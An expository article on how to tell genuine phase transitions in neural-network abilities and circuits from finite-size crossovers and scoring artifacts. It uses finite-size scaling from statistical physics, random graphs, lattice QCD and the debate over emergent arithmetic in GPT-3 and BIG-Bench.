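# Telling Genuine Phase Transitions in Neural Network Mechanisms from Measurement Artifacts

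## Phase transitions and how finite systems are tested for them

A phase transition is a change in the organization of a system that occurs at a definite value of some external condition. Water freezes at 0°C, and iron stops being a magnet above a certain temperature. Neural network researchers have recently borrowed the term for cases where an ability, or a piece of a network's internal machinery, is almost undetectable for a long stretch and then appears after a little more training or in a somewhat larger network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the internals of networks, uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift of this kind, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous. That is a sensible convention for a survey, but it means that calling a shift a phase transition doesn't tell the reader whether it was discontinuous.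 Physicists use the term more narrowly and have tests for whether a change qualifies.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters; the language models behind chatbots have billions. Training changes the parameters in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. A language model's loss is low when it gave a high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain several attention heads. At each position in a text, a head selects certain earlier positions and brings information forward from them. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce the network's behavior on a given task, and it can consist of only a few heads. To see when a circuit forms, researchers examine checkpoints,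 which are copies of the model that its developers saved at successive points in training. They may also repeat the whole run with a different seed, the number that determines random choices in training such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data.

Abruptness matters because developers have to judge models before they are finished. They extrapolate from small models to a large one that hasn't been trained yet, and they test checkpoints during training. Both methods work well if abilities grow gradually. But if a small increase in size or training time can bring a new ability, then, as Barez and colleagues point out, tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model, and trends fitted to small models predict large ones poorly. Some forecasting is still possible. The survey describes work in which researchers trained small models a little further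 on the task in question, measured how far this moved the onset of an ability toward weaker models, and used the shift to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

An ability and the circuit behind it can change at different rates. A network's accuracy may rise suddenly even though the circuit has been growing slowly for a long time. A score may also jump while the outputs it measures improve smoothly, which is a metric artifact. A claim that a change was abrupt is therefore incomplete without specifying which quantity is supposed to have changed abruptly.

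### Three kinds of change

The order parameter is a measured quantity that shows which phase a system is in. In a magnet, it is the average alignment of the atoms' magnetic moments, which is near zero when they point in random directions and large when they line up. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies to cause the transition, such as temperature. The size variable, such as the number of atoms, is the quantity that grows toward infinity while the system otherwise stays the same kind. In a network, the order parameter might be the strength of a circuit and the control parameter the share of the available examples used for training, but a size variable is harder to find.

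At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, and both phases can coexist, as ice and water do in a glass. At a continuous transition (many texts say "second-order"), the order parameter changes without a jump, but in an infinite system the change is not smooth. Typically, the order parameter is exactly zero on one side and starts to rise at a definite point, with a kink or a vertical tangent. A crossover is a change between two regimes that stays smooth however large the system becomes, though it can be fast and the two regimes can differ as much as two phases do.

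*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) gives the textbook definitions of phase transitions in terms of the free energy, a function of temperature that can be differentiated to get a system's average properties. A transition is first-order if the free energy is continuous but its first derivative does not exist there, and second-order if the first derivative exists but the second does not.

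First-order and continuous transitions also differ in their physical signs, which the later tests check for. Canossa (2026), in *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction*, describes how a system near a first-order transition spends part of its time in each phase (coexistence), and how it can stay in the old phase when cooled carefully below the transition temperature and in the new phase when heated back above it. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Continuous transitions have a diverging correlation length, with neither coexistence nor hysteresis. The correlation length is the distance over which the state of one part of the system is informative about the state of another, and at a continuous transition it grows until it spans the whole system.

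### Why no finite system has a singularity

A jump or a kink is a mathematical singularity, and strictly speaking, no finite system of the kind these theories describe has one. The averages that physicists compute for a system with finitely many configurations are ratios of finite sums of exponentials. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) stresses that only an infinite sum of this kind can produce a singularity.

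*Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) presents a puzzle as a set of statements that cannot all be true: real systems are finite, real systems undergo phase transitions, phase transitions are singularities, and finite systems have no singularities. Hohm resolves it for practical purposes with the example of a freezing bucket of water. The bucket contains roughly $10^{25}$ molecules and its free energy is perfectly smooth, but near 0°C the change is so steep that no instrument could tell it from a jump. The infinite system is a tool for finding where large finite systems behave like this.

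A transition is genuine if the change keeps sharpening toward a singularity as the size variable grows, and it is a crossover if the sharpening stops. The two can look the same at any single size. Tan, Aarts and colleagues (2026) explain this using the correlation length in *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories*. The correlation length cannot exceed the size of a finite lattice, and this limit smooths even a true transition into what they call a finite-volume crossover.

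The theorems concern systems in thermal equilibrium. A training run is not in equilibrium, because the network keeps changing until the budget runs out. The theorems therefore don't justify using the test on neural networks. The test still makes sense, because researchers can measure whether a curve steepens with size.

### A random graph, with numbers

One example is a random graph of $n$ nodes in which each pair is linked independently with probability $p = c/n$. The mean degree, or average number of links per node, is then about $c$. A cluster is a set of nodes connected to one another by paths of links. The order parameter is the share of all nodes in the largest cluster, the control parameter is $c$, and the size variable is $n$.

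For finite $n$, the average share is a sum over all possible graphs on $n$ nodes, where each term has a factor $p$ for every link present and $1-p$ for every link missing. This sum is a polynomial in $p$, so it has no jumps or kinks.

For large $n$, though, the behavior changes at $c = 1$. *The probability of unusually large components in the near-critical Erdős-Rényi graph* (Roberts, 2016) states that the largest cluster has on the order of $\log n$ nodes below this threshold and on the order of $n$ above it. The logarithm only doubles, from about 7 to about 14, between a thousand and a million nodes, so below the threshold the largest cluster's share of the nodes goes to zero. Above the threshold, a node stays outside the giant cluster only if none of its neighbors belongs to it. If the giant cluster has share $S$, this happens with probability $e^{-cS}$, so $S = 1 - e^{-cS}$. The solution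 is about 0.18 at $c = 1.1$, 0.58 at $c = 1.5$ and 0.80 at $c = 2$. Just above the threshold it is close to $2(c-1)$, which agrees with the $2\epsilon n$ nodes that *Random subgraphs of finite graphs* gives for a mean degree of $1 + \epsilon$.

In the infinite limit, then, the share is zero up to $c = 1$ and leaves zero with a slope of 2. There is a kink and no jump: a continuous transition. (The older literature can mislead on this point. *Cluster tails for critical power-law inhomogeneous random graphs* (2014) recalls that Erdős and Rényi, who discovered the effect, found a "double jump". What jumps twice is the order of magnitude of the number of nodes, from $\log n$ to $n^{2/3}$ to $n$. The share does nothing of the sort.)

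At $c = 1$ the largest cluster has roughly $n^{2/3}$ nodes, so its share is roughly $n^{-1/3}$, or about 0.1 for a thousand nodes, 0.01 for a million and 0.001 for a billion. The finite graph departs visibly from the limiting curve in a window where $c$ is within about $n^{-1/3}$ of 1. This window is roughly 0.9 to 1.1 for a thousand nodes and 0.99 to 1.01 for a million. Nachmias and Peres show in *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window* that the size of the largest cluster does not settle near one value inside the window, so two graphs with the same $n$ and $c$ can differ by a sizable factor, while outside it repeated graphs agree closely.

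Compare this with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve

$$m(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c-1)/w}},$$

whose width $w$ does not depend on $n$. It climbs from 10 to 90 percent over a distance of $4.4w$. With $w = 0.1$ that distance is 0.44 for a thousand nodes, for a million and for any number after that. Drawn on a wide enough axis it looks like a cliff, and it is a crossover all the same. Someone who had data at $n = 1{,}000$ only could see that a curve was rounded near $c = 1$ and could not see whether the rounding would last.

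Below the threshold, early signs of a genuine transition fade as the system grows, while those of the sigmoid stay equally strong. At $c = 0.9$, the largest cluster of a thousand-node graph still holds a few percent of the nodes. In a million-node graph at the same $c$, the asymptotic formula in *Random subgraphs of finite graphs* gives a largest cluster of about 1,400 nodes, or 0.14 percent.

### The scaling form

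One formula sums up how finite systems approach a continuous transition:

$$m = n^{-b}\,F\big((c - c^*)\,n^{a}\big).$$

Here $m$ is the order parameter, $c$ the control parameter, $c^*$ its critical value and $n$ the size variable. As $n$ grows, the exponent $a$ sets how fast the window narrows and $b$ sets how fast the order parameter falls at the critical point. The function $F$ is the same for every size. For the random graph, $c^* = 1$ and $a = b = 1/3$. For large positive $x$, $F(x)$ approaches $2x$ and the powers of $n$ cancel, leaving the known limit $2(c-1)$.

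Canossa shows how the formula follows from the correlation length on a lattice. In an infinite system, that length diverges as $|1 - T/T_c|^{-\nu}$ when the temperature $T$ approaches its critical value $T_c$. In a system $L$ sites across, it cannot exceed $L$. The finite system therefore starts to behave differently from the infinite one when $|1 - T/T_c|$ is about $L^{-1/\nu}$, and the rounding and shift of the transition both scale as this power of $L$. With $L$ as the size variable, $a$ is $1/\nu$.

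If the form holds, plotting $m\,n^{b}$ against $(c - c^*)\,n^{a}$ puts the curves for all sizes on top of one another, which physicists call data collapse. A collapse based on only a few sizes deserves some suspicion, because whoever draws the plot chooses $c^*$, $a$ and $b$. Small systems also deviate from the form even when it holds for large ones. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the same formula for a sequence of models and adds a correction that shrinks as a further power of the size. That correction is real, but it can also be used to explain away an imperfect collapse.

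A first-order transition fits the same template with $b = 0$, because the jump does not shrink, and, in ordinary thermal systems, with $a = 1$ when $n$ counts the parts. For a crossover $a = 0$: the curve settles into a fixed shape. An eightfold increase in size then has quite different consequences in the three cases, with the random graph standing for continuous transitions:

| | Width of the change | Peak of (size × variance) | Distribution over repeats in the middle of the change |
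|---|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | one eighth | 8 times as high | two peaks at a fixed distance, with a deepening dip between them |
| Continuous transition (random graph) | one half | 2 times as high | no two peaks that stay apart |
| Crossover | unchanged | unchanged | usually one peak, which narrows |

### The tests, in order

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) order the tests for network researchers from least to most strict, and a claim can fail at any of them. In grokking, a network begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. They consider the common practice of fitting a sigmoid to a single training run and declaring a transition to be far short of the standard in the physics literature.

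The first test is to plot the order parameter against the control parameter for several system sizes and check whether the rise gets narrower as size increases. This needs no fitting. The claim of a transition fails if the curves coincide, or if they shift sideways or upward without getting steeper. Passing is only weak evidence, because a crossover also sharpens until the system is larger than its natural correlation length. If the range of sizes is too short, any fast crossover will look like a transition. The sideways shift is also informative because, according to *The QCD phase diagram for small densities from imaginary chemical potential*, the apparent critical point approaches its final position as a power of the volume, with exponent 1 for a first-order transition, a smaller positive exponent for a continuous one, and 0 for a crossover.

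Next come the Binder cumulants. The Binder cumulant is a ratio of moments of the order parameter,

$$U_4 = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the brackets stand for an average over repeats, which in network studies usually means seeds. If $m$ scatters around zero in a bell curve, $\langle m^4\rangle$ equals $3\langle m^2\rangle^2$ and $U_4$ is 0. If $m$ has a definite size and only its sign varies, $U_4$ is 2/3. Tan and colleagues use these two limits, and the crossing of the curves between them, to locate the critical point of their lattice model. The crossing follows from the scaling form. Both $\langle m^4\rangle$ and $\langle m^2\rangle^2$ carry a factor $n^{-4b}$, which cancels, so $U_4$ depends on $(c - c^*)\,n^a$ alone, and at $c = c^*$ it has the same value for every size. With a crossover there is no common point: the curves never meet, or each pair meets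 somewhere else and the meeting places wander off as the sizes grow. (For an order parameter that is always positive the lower limit of 0 no longer applies, and a crossing is weaker evidence.)

Another test uses the susceptibility, which measures how much the order parameter fluctuates. Physicists calculate it by multiplying the variance of $m$ over many repeats by the system size $n$. When the parts of a system vary almost independently, the variance of their average falls as $1/n$, so the susceptibility stays constant as $n$ increases. Near a transition the parts vary together, and the susceptibility develops a peak that grows as $n^{1-2b}$, according to the scaling form. The peak grows as $n^{1/3}$ for the random graph and as $n$ for a first-order transition. If the peak levels off as $n$ increases, the claim of a transition fails.

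Network studies usually report the variance across seeds without multiplying it by size $n$. The peak of this unscaled variance falls as $1/n$ for a crossover, falls more slowly for a continuous transition, and stays constant for a first-order one. A variance that shrinks with size therefore does not prove there is a crossover. The variance is also hard to estimate. If results are normally distributed, its relative error at a single size is about 70 percent with 5 seeds and about 20 percent with 50.

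In a well-known case from physics, the susceptibility peak did not grow with system size. In the first moments of the universe, matter was a hot plasma of quarks and gluons, which combined into protons, neutrons and related particles as it cooled. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of these particles, and for years physicists did not know whether this change was a phase transition. Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2006), in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*, computed the susceptibility on lattices whose volumes differed by a factor of eight. A first-order transition would have raised the peak eightfold, and a continuous one somewhat less, but they saw no dependence on volume. They then removed the error due to the lattice spacing and extrapolated an inverse susceptibility to infinite volume, where it should be zero for a true transition.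 The result was 22 ± 2, eleven standard errors from zero. The change was therefore a crossover, even though the state of matter changed completely. *Lattice QCD* (2014) compares this result with the one for the theory without quarks, on the same three lattice volumes. In that theory the peak does grow with volume, and the transition is real.

This test is not always conclusive. *Finite size scaling study of $N_{\text{f}}=4$ finite density QCD on the lattice* (2013) examined a related theory at two nearby settings. At one, the peak grew in proportion to the volume, which established a first-order transition. At the other, it grew mildly, formulas with and without a term linear in the volume fitted about equally well, and the paper leaves open whether the change was a weak first-order transition or a crossover. The ambiguity remained even though the field has an agreed theory, an obvious size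 variable and a great deal of computing time, which is a reason for caution when a network study draws a firm conclusion from three model sizes.

The last tests concern whether the transition is first-order or continuous. Near a first-order transition, repeats fall into two groups, one in each phase, with few in between. Canossa explains that these intermediate cases become rarer as the system grows because the boundary between the two phases in a mixed state adds free energy, and larger systems have larger boundaries. Small systems near a continuous transition can also show two peaks, but these draw together as the system grows. Two clusters of seeds at a single model size therefore do not yet show a first-order transition, but they are a reason to train other sizes. The Binder cumulant $U_4$ is also sensitive to this split into two groups. If a fraction $w$ of the repeats sits at some value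 $M$ and the rest sit near zero, then $\langle m^4\rangle/\langle m^2\rangle^2$ is about $1/w$ and $U_4$ is about $1 - 1/(3w)$, which is −2.3 for $w = 0.1$. A markedly negative minimum thus hints at coexistence, though a single peak with a long tail can also produce one.

Hysteresis is another sign of a first-order transition. To test for it, the experimenter slowly raises the control parameter through the transition, lowers it again, and checks whether the system switches at the same value both times. With a network, this could mean starting training from a solution that belongs to the other phase and checking whether it survives. If both routes lead to the same state at every setting, there is no hysteresis and little support for a first-order transition. A hysteresis loop is convincing only if it persists when the sweep slows down, because any system that responds slowly lags behind a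 control parameter that changes too fast.

*Frustration without Glass* (2026), a study of a physical model of compatibility on networks, uses three findings together to argue against a crossover: cumulant curves that meet at a stable point, a susceptibility peak that grows and narrows, and a common scaling variable. It also reports a distribution with one peak, noting that this counts against an obvious first-order transition but that a single histogram of this kind cannot establish a continuous one.

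### When model size plays both parts

All these tests need two separate quantities, a control parameter that brings about the change and a measure of the system's size. Many of the best-known claims about language models are based on only one. They rely on a threshold in a plot of an ability, or the strength of a circuit, against the number of parameters. Parameter count is the control parameter in such a plot, so there is no separate size variable to increase.

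Suppose we fix the link probability of a random graph at $p = 1/1000$ and keep adding nodes, so that the mean degree is $n/1000$. The largest cluster contains a small share of the nodes at $n = 500$, about a tenth at 1,000, about 0.58 at 1,500 and about 0.80 at 2,000. A giant cluster does emerge at around 1,000 nodes, and the plot looks like many in the literature on large models. But each mean degree occurs at only one size, so these data can't show whether the change sharpens with size, however many nodes we add. We can test this by also varying a second quantity that shifts the threshold, in this case $p$. With $p$ at one in a million, the rise begins at a million nodes, and when both series are plotted against $n \times p$, the transition window is about a tenth as wide in the second series as in the first.

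Zhao defines an ability as a function of a model's position $s$ in some sequence and a task condition $\lambda$. A change in ability is a candidate for emergence if the curve against $\lambda$ is smooth for every finite $s$ and approaches a sharp limit as $s$ grows. A curve against $s$ alone does not meet this definition, which also includes the model sequence, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule.

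One option is to measure system size by the task instead of the network. Bi and colleagues keep the network fixed and enlarge an arithmetic task, with the share of examples used for training as the control parameter. They reject width, depth and parameter count as size variables because changing them produces a different class of model, whereas a size variable should enlarge the same kind of system. They acknowledge that if the task grows far enough, the fixed network's capacity becomes the bottleneck and the experiment starts to measure something else.

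Another way out is to accept width as the size variable, keep the depth fixed, and vary something other than size. The objection of Bi and colleagues applies to model families in which width, depth and training settings all change together, but it is weaker when only the width grows and the relevant ratios stay constant. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) describes learning problems by two such ratios, network width to data dimension and number of examples to data dimension. Its control parameter is the step size of training, and its Binder cumulants for different matrix sizes cross at one step size and collapse onto one curve after rescaling. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) takes the same approach to networks that store patterns and recall them from partial cues. The size variable is the number of neurons, and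 the control parameter is the storage load, the number of patterns relative to the number of neurons. The curves steepen with size and the cumulants cross at nearly the same load. From this and the susceptibility, the paper concludes that the loss of recall at high load is a genuine transition rather than a finite-size artifact. Both systems are far simpler than a language model, but they show that a network can have a proper size variable.

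The amount of training data can also serve as the system size. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) puts the number of training examples into the scaling form where a physicist would put the length of a lattice, and uses the loss as its order parameter. Bi and colleagues hold that loss and accuracy cannot serve as order parameters because they do not probe a network's internal geometry. The tests work equally well on behavioral and internal quantities, but a transition in the loss is a change in behavior, so anyone who claims that a circuit appears abruptly has to measure the circuit.

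A sequence of checkpoints from one training run gives a single curve against time at a single system size. A steep step in that curve is compatible with anything from a first-order transition to an ordinary crossover. Learning can produce such steps even when the system is not large. Barez and colleagues describe theoretical work on simplified networks in which training lingers near a series of flat regions of the loss and drops quickly from each to the next. Averaging over seeds can hide these steps, because runs that each jump at a different time can have a smooth mean. A claim that a phase transition occurs during training therefore calls for data from individual runs, with time as the control parameter and some separate measure of size that varies between groups of runs.

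The amount of data is also easily confounded with training time and model size, since more training steps usually mean more examples seen, and developers often give larger models more text. Zhao splits the distance between a real model and its ideal limit into three parts, due to incomplete optimization, the finite model and the finite sample. An apparent threshold in model size can come from any of the three, unless the experimenter varied the number of parameters while holding the data fixed and training every model to a comparable point.

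## Arithmetic in the GPT-3 models: how a score can create a jump

GPT-3 is a family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. The models share one design and differ mainly in size. OpenAI trained them to predict text, not specifically to do arithmetic. On three-digit addition, the model with 6 billion parameters was right 1 percent of the time, the one with 13 billion 8 percent, and the largest, with 175 billion, 80 percent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate that followed, compares these figures with the overall loss, which fell smoothly over the same range of sizes.

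The debate began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of such cases. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a plot of score against size, performance stays near random guessing up to some critical scale and then climbs well above chance. The paper also calls this a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in overall behavior that nobody could have foreseen by examining smaller systems. This definition depends on the change being unpredictable. It doesn't require the rise to have any particular steepness or include a second quantity that could serve as a size variable, so it is much less demanding than a physicist's definition.

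Arithmetic was the leading example, and the first that Wei and colleagues plot. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests for language models, includes three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications. GPT-3's score on these problems stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The score of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. For four- and five-digit problems, Wei and colleagues put the GPT-3 threshold at 175 billion. Arithmetic is a convenient test because an answer is right or wrong, researchers can generate as many questions as they need, and the number of digits sets the difficulty.

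Wei and colleagues do not treat these thresholds as fixed. Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters scored near chance, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Wei and colleagues also warn that exact match, the usual score for arithmetic, may make small, compounding improvements look like a jump because it gives a point only if the whole answer is correct.

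### From a smooth loss to a steep score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that suspicion into a calculation. It starts from the loss per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word (here, a digit of the answer). Suppose this loss falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$,

$$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{-\gamma},$$

with positive constants $c$ and $\gamma$. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. The probability of getting a single token right is therefore

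$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)} = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{-\gamma}\big),$$

which rises smoothly toward 1. Exact match on an answer of $L$ tokens requires $L$ successes in a row. If the successes are independent, the accuracy is

$$p(N)^L = \exp\!\big(-L\,(N/c)^{-\gamma}\big).$$

For an answer of five tokens this gives:

| Probability per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
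| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Under exact match, a model looks incompetent when it gets half its digits right and fairly good when it gets nine in ten right. The last column would have shown the model's steady improvement throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues add two further causes of apparent jumps: tests that are too short and a shortage of large models. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.3 gets about one five-token answer in 400 right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, and a reader will conclude that it can't add at all. The shortage of large models leaves very few points on the steep part of the curve.

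They say that the power law is only an illustration, and they acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A missed carry, for example, can spoil two neighboring digits at once. When errors cluster like this, the probability that the whole answer is right is higher than $p^L$.

Even so, the formula fits the three-digit figures above fairly well. It implies that the negative logarithm of the accuracy falls as a power of $N$. For accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 percent, the negative logarithm is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22, giving an exponent of 0.78 between the first two models and 0.93 between the last two. A single curve with $\gamma = 0.9$ through the middle point predicts 0.6 percent for the smallest model and 78 percent for the largest. Three points can't confirm a formula with two adjustable constants, but the fit shows that a sequence like 1, 8, 80 need not contain a jump.

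### The tests on GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

If the score creates the jump, scoring the same outputs differently should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from the four GPT-3 models that the public could query in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply with model size. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one must add, delete or change to reach the correct answer. By this measure the models improved gradually with size, and the number of edits grew roughly in proportion to answer length, as the calculation predicts.

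Their next test kept exact match but used many more questions. All four models, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer. Accuracy had therefore looked flat at zero partly because the earlier test had too few questions to detect low scores. Berti and colleagues object that the plot of this result has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look modest. They are right that the plot understates the rise. But a large rise can still be smooth, and the above-chance scores are evidence against the idea that the smaller models had no ability at all.

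Four model sizes, though, are too few to reveal a discontinuity or to establish that edit distance changes smoothly between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. With $\gamma = 0.9$, exact-match accuracy needs a 31-fold increase in parameters to go from 10 to 90 percent, and the two largest models differ by a factor of 26, so nearly the whole rise can fall between them.

The choice of edit distance drew objections too. In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that anyone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and of little use. Berti and colleagues show that edit distance can also be small when the numerical error is large. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is only one edit away although it is off by 7,000.

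Both objections show that edit distance is a poor measure of whether a model is useful for arithmetic. Here, however, it is used only to find out whether the outputs changed abruptly, and it doesn't have to reward the right things to do that. Wei's more important point is that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth substitute score let researchers forecast exact match in a larger model from results on small ones, though a score that did would be very valuable. The forecasts from fine-tuned small models that Barez and colleagues describe partly answer this point, over a limited range of computation.

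For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. They first screened BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics with a score that divides the total change across a family by the typical change from one model to the next. At most 5 metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of cases that Wei had annotated by hand, 4 metrics showed emergence, and two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed abilities. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model's most probable option is the correct one.

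That count fits their account, but it would be more telling next to the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two popular metrics. The screening score also depends heavily on its cutoff. Berti and colleagues note that four models with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get a value of 8.5, far below the cutoff of 100 that they attribute to the analysis, although most readers would see a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues raise a further problem that affects everyone who searches such collections for jumps. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, some combinations will look abrupt by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million. It is nearer 90,000, which is still plenty.)

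Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to produce sudden gains in image models, which were not known to show them. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the count stayed near zero and then climbed steeply. Networks that classified handwritten digits or characters gave a similar result when they were scored only on whether they classified several images in a row correctly. A score can therefore produce a convincing jump by itself. These tests don't establish that it did so in any particular language model, and for some tasks Wei and colleagues had already found evidence against that explanation.

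Wei and colleagues had rescored LaMDA on three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences an output shares with a reference answer. The scores still rose at the same model size. The team also plotted the loss on the correct answers for six tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were near random, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But on three tasks, one of them a modified form of arithmetic, the loss had an elbow at the size where the score began to rise. In his blog post, Wei concedes that the elbow in arithmetic is mild and stresses another task, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the kink is large. A scoring threshold cannot cause a kink in the loss, but an ordinary crossover could, as could a difference in how one of the few LaMDA models was trained.

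### Longer answers shift the curve without sharpening it

The tests from physics can be applied to the artifact itself, with the answer length $L$ as the size variable and $x = N/c$ as the control parameter. The accuracy formula can be rewritten as

$$\exp(-L\,x^{-\gamma}) = \exp\!\Big(-\big(x/L^{1/\gamma}\big)^{-\gamma}\Big).$$

The curve for $L$ tokens is therefore the one-token curve with every $x$ multiplied by $L^{1/\gamma}$. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve to the right by $(\ln L)/\gamma$ without changing its shape. Accuracy reaches 10 percent where $L x^{-\gamma} = 2.30$ and 90 percent where $L x^{-\gamma} = 0.105$, so the two values of $x$ differ by a factor of $21.9^{1/\gamma}$ for every $L$. The greatest slope, at an accuracy of 37 percent, is $\gamma/e$ per unit of $\ln x$ and is also independent of $L$.

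With $\gamma = 0.9$, going from five tokens to fifty multiplies the model size at the midpoint by 13, but the rise still spans a 31-fold increase in model size. On a linear axis, the rise therefore becomes 13 times wider. In a random graph with a fixed link probability, the threshold also moves to larger sizes when that probability is lower, but the window shrinks relative to the threshold. Here the relative width stays the same, so the artifact fails the first test and counts as a crossover, however steep it looks in a single plot.

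This also shows that data collapse alone is not sufficient evidence of a phase transition. Dividing $x$ by a power of $L$ makes the accuracy curves for all lengths coincide perfectly, as the scaling form requires with $c^* = 0$. But the change is a crossover, because the exponent, $-1/\gamma$, is negative, which means the window widens as $L$ grows.

The choice of axis can also mislead. The same curves seem to sharpen as answers get longer when they are plotted against the probability per token. Accuracy rises from 10 to 90 percent between probabilities of 0.63 and 0.98 for five tokens, and between 0.955 and 0.998 for fifty. But the midpoint keeps moving toward 1 as the answers get longer and never settles at a value that a model could cross. If the curves for long answers are plotted against the logarithm of the error rate per token, they again shift without sharpening.

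Some scores do sharpen around a fixed point, however. In the general case Zhao describes, a model has a continuous underlying score, and the benchmark reports only the probability that this score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model passes an exam by answering more than half of $n$ questions correctly. If it answers each question correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of passing rises from 10 to 90 percent over a range of $p$ centered on one half and about $1.3/\sqrt{n}$ wide. The width is 0.13 for a hundred questions and 0.013 for ten thousand. The pass rate would satisfy the narrowing test with an exponent of 1/2, even if $p$ grew smoothly with model size. Finite-size scaling therefore detects the exact-match artifact but not every scoring artifact, so a network study has to choose an order parameter with no pass mark built in. Zhao recommends using a continuous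 score where one exists, reporting results separately for questions of different difficulty, testing different prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

Wei's blog post also responds to criticisms of the plots. Some critics had blamed the logarithmic horizontal axis, so he redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic curve on a linear one, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. The formula would be expected to give the same result, since its curve is S-shaped on either axis. Others had argued that accuracy would surely look smooth if someone trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei accepts that they may be right, but he cares more that the scores below the threshold are flat and don't help predict the rise, and that some behaviors are unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation. This is a serious claim for anyone who has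 to judge a model in advance. Wei does not claim that the rise is discontinuous, however, and he and Schaeffer and colleagues hardly disagree on that narrower question.

### Thresholds under continuous scores

A stronger challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted ability against the loss on that text instead of model size. They trained three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss did equally well on twelve benchmarks, whatever their size.

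On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, along with its Chinese translation.

To rule out a metric artifact, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the average probability of the correct option, stayed flat and then rose near the same loss. The second was the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps disappear. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score improved even before the threshold,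 which at first appears to confirm Schaeffer and colleagues' result.

Du and colleagues explain why it does not. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option a probability of a quarter scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has stopped favoring one letter, and gains in knowledge appear only below 0.75. Du and colleagues suspect that the LaMDA plot divides the score by the number of options, in which case only the largest LaMDA model beats guessing on the four tasks shown. The reply is right that a continuous score can be smooth because it mixes in something irrelevant. It also casts doubt on measures that use only the probability of the correct option's text, because the probabilities of wrong options can rise at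 the same time. Wei and colleagues had observed that the probabilities of right and wrong options in LaMDA changed together and separated only at the size where accuracy improved.

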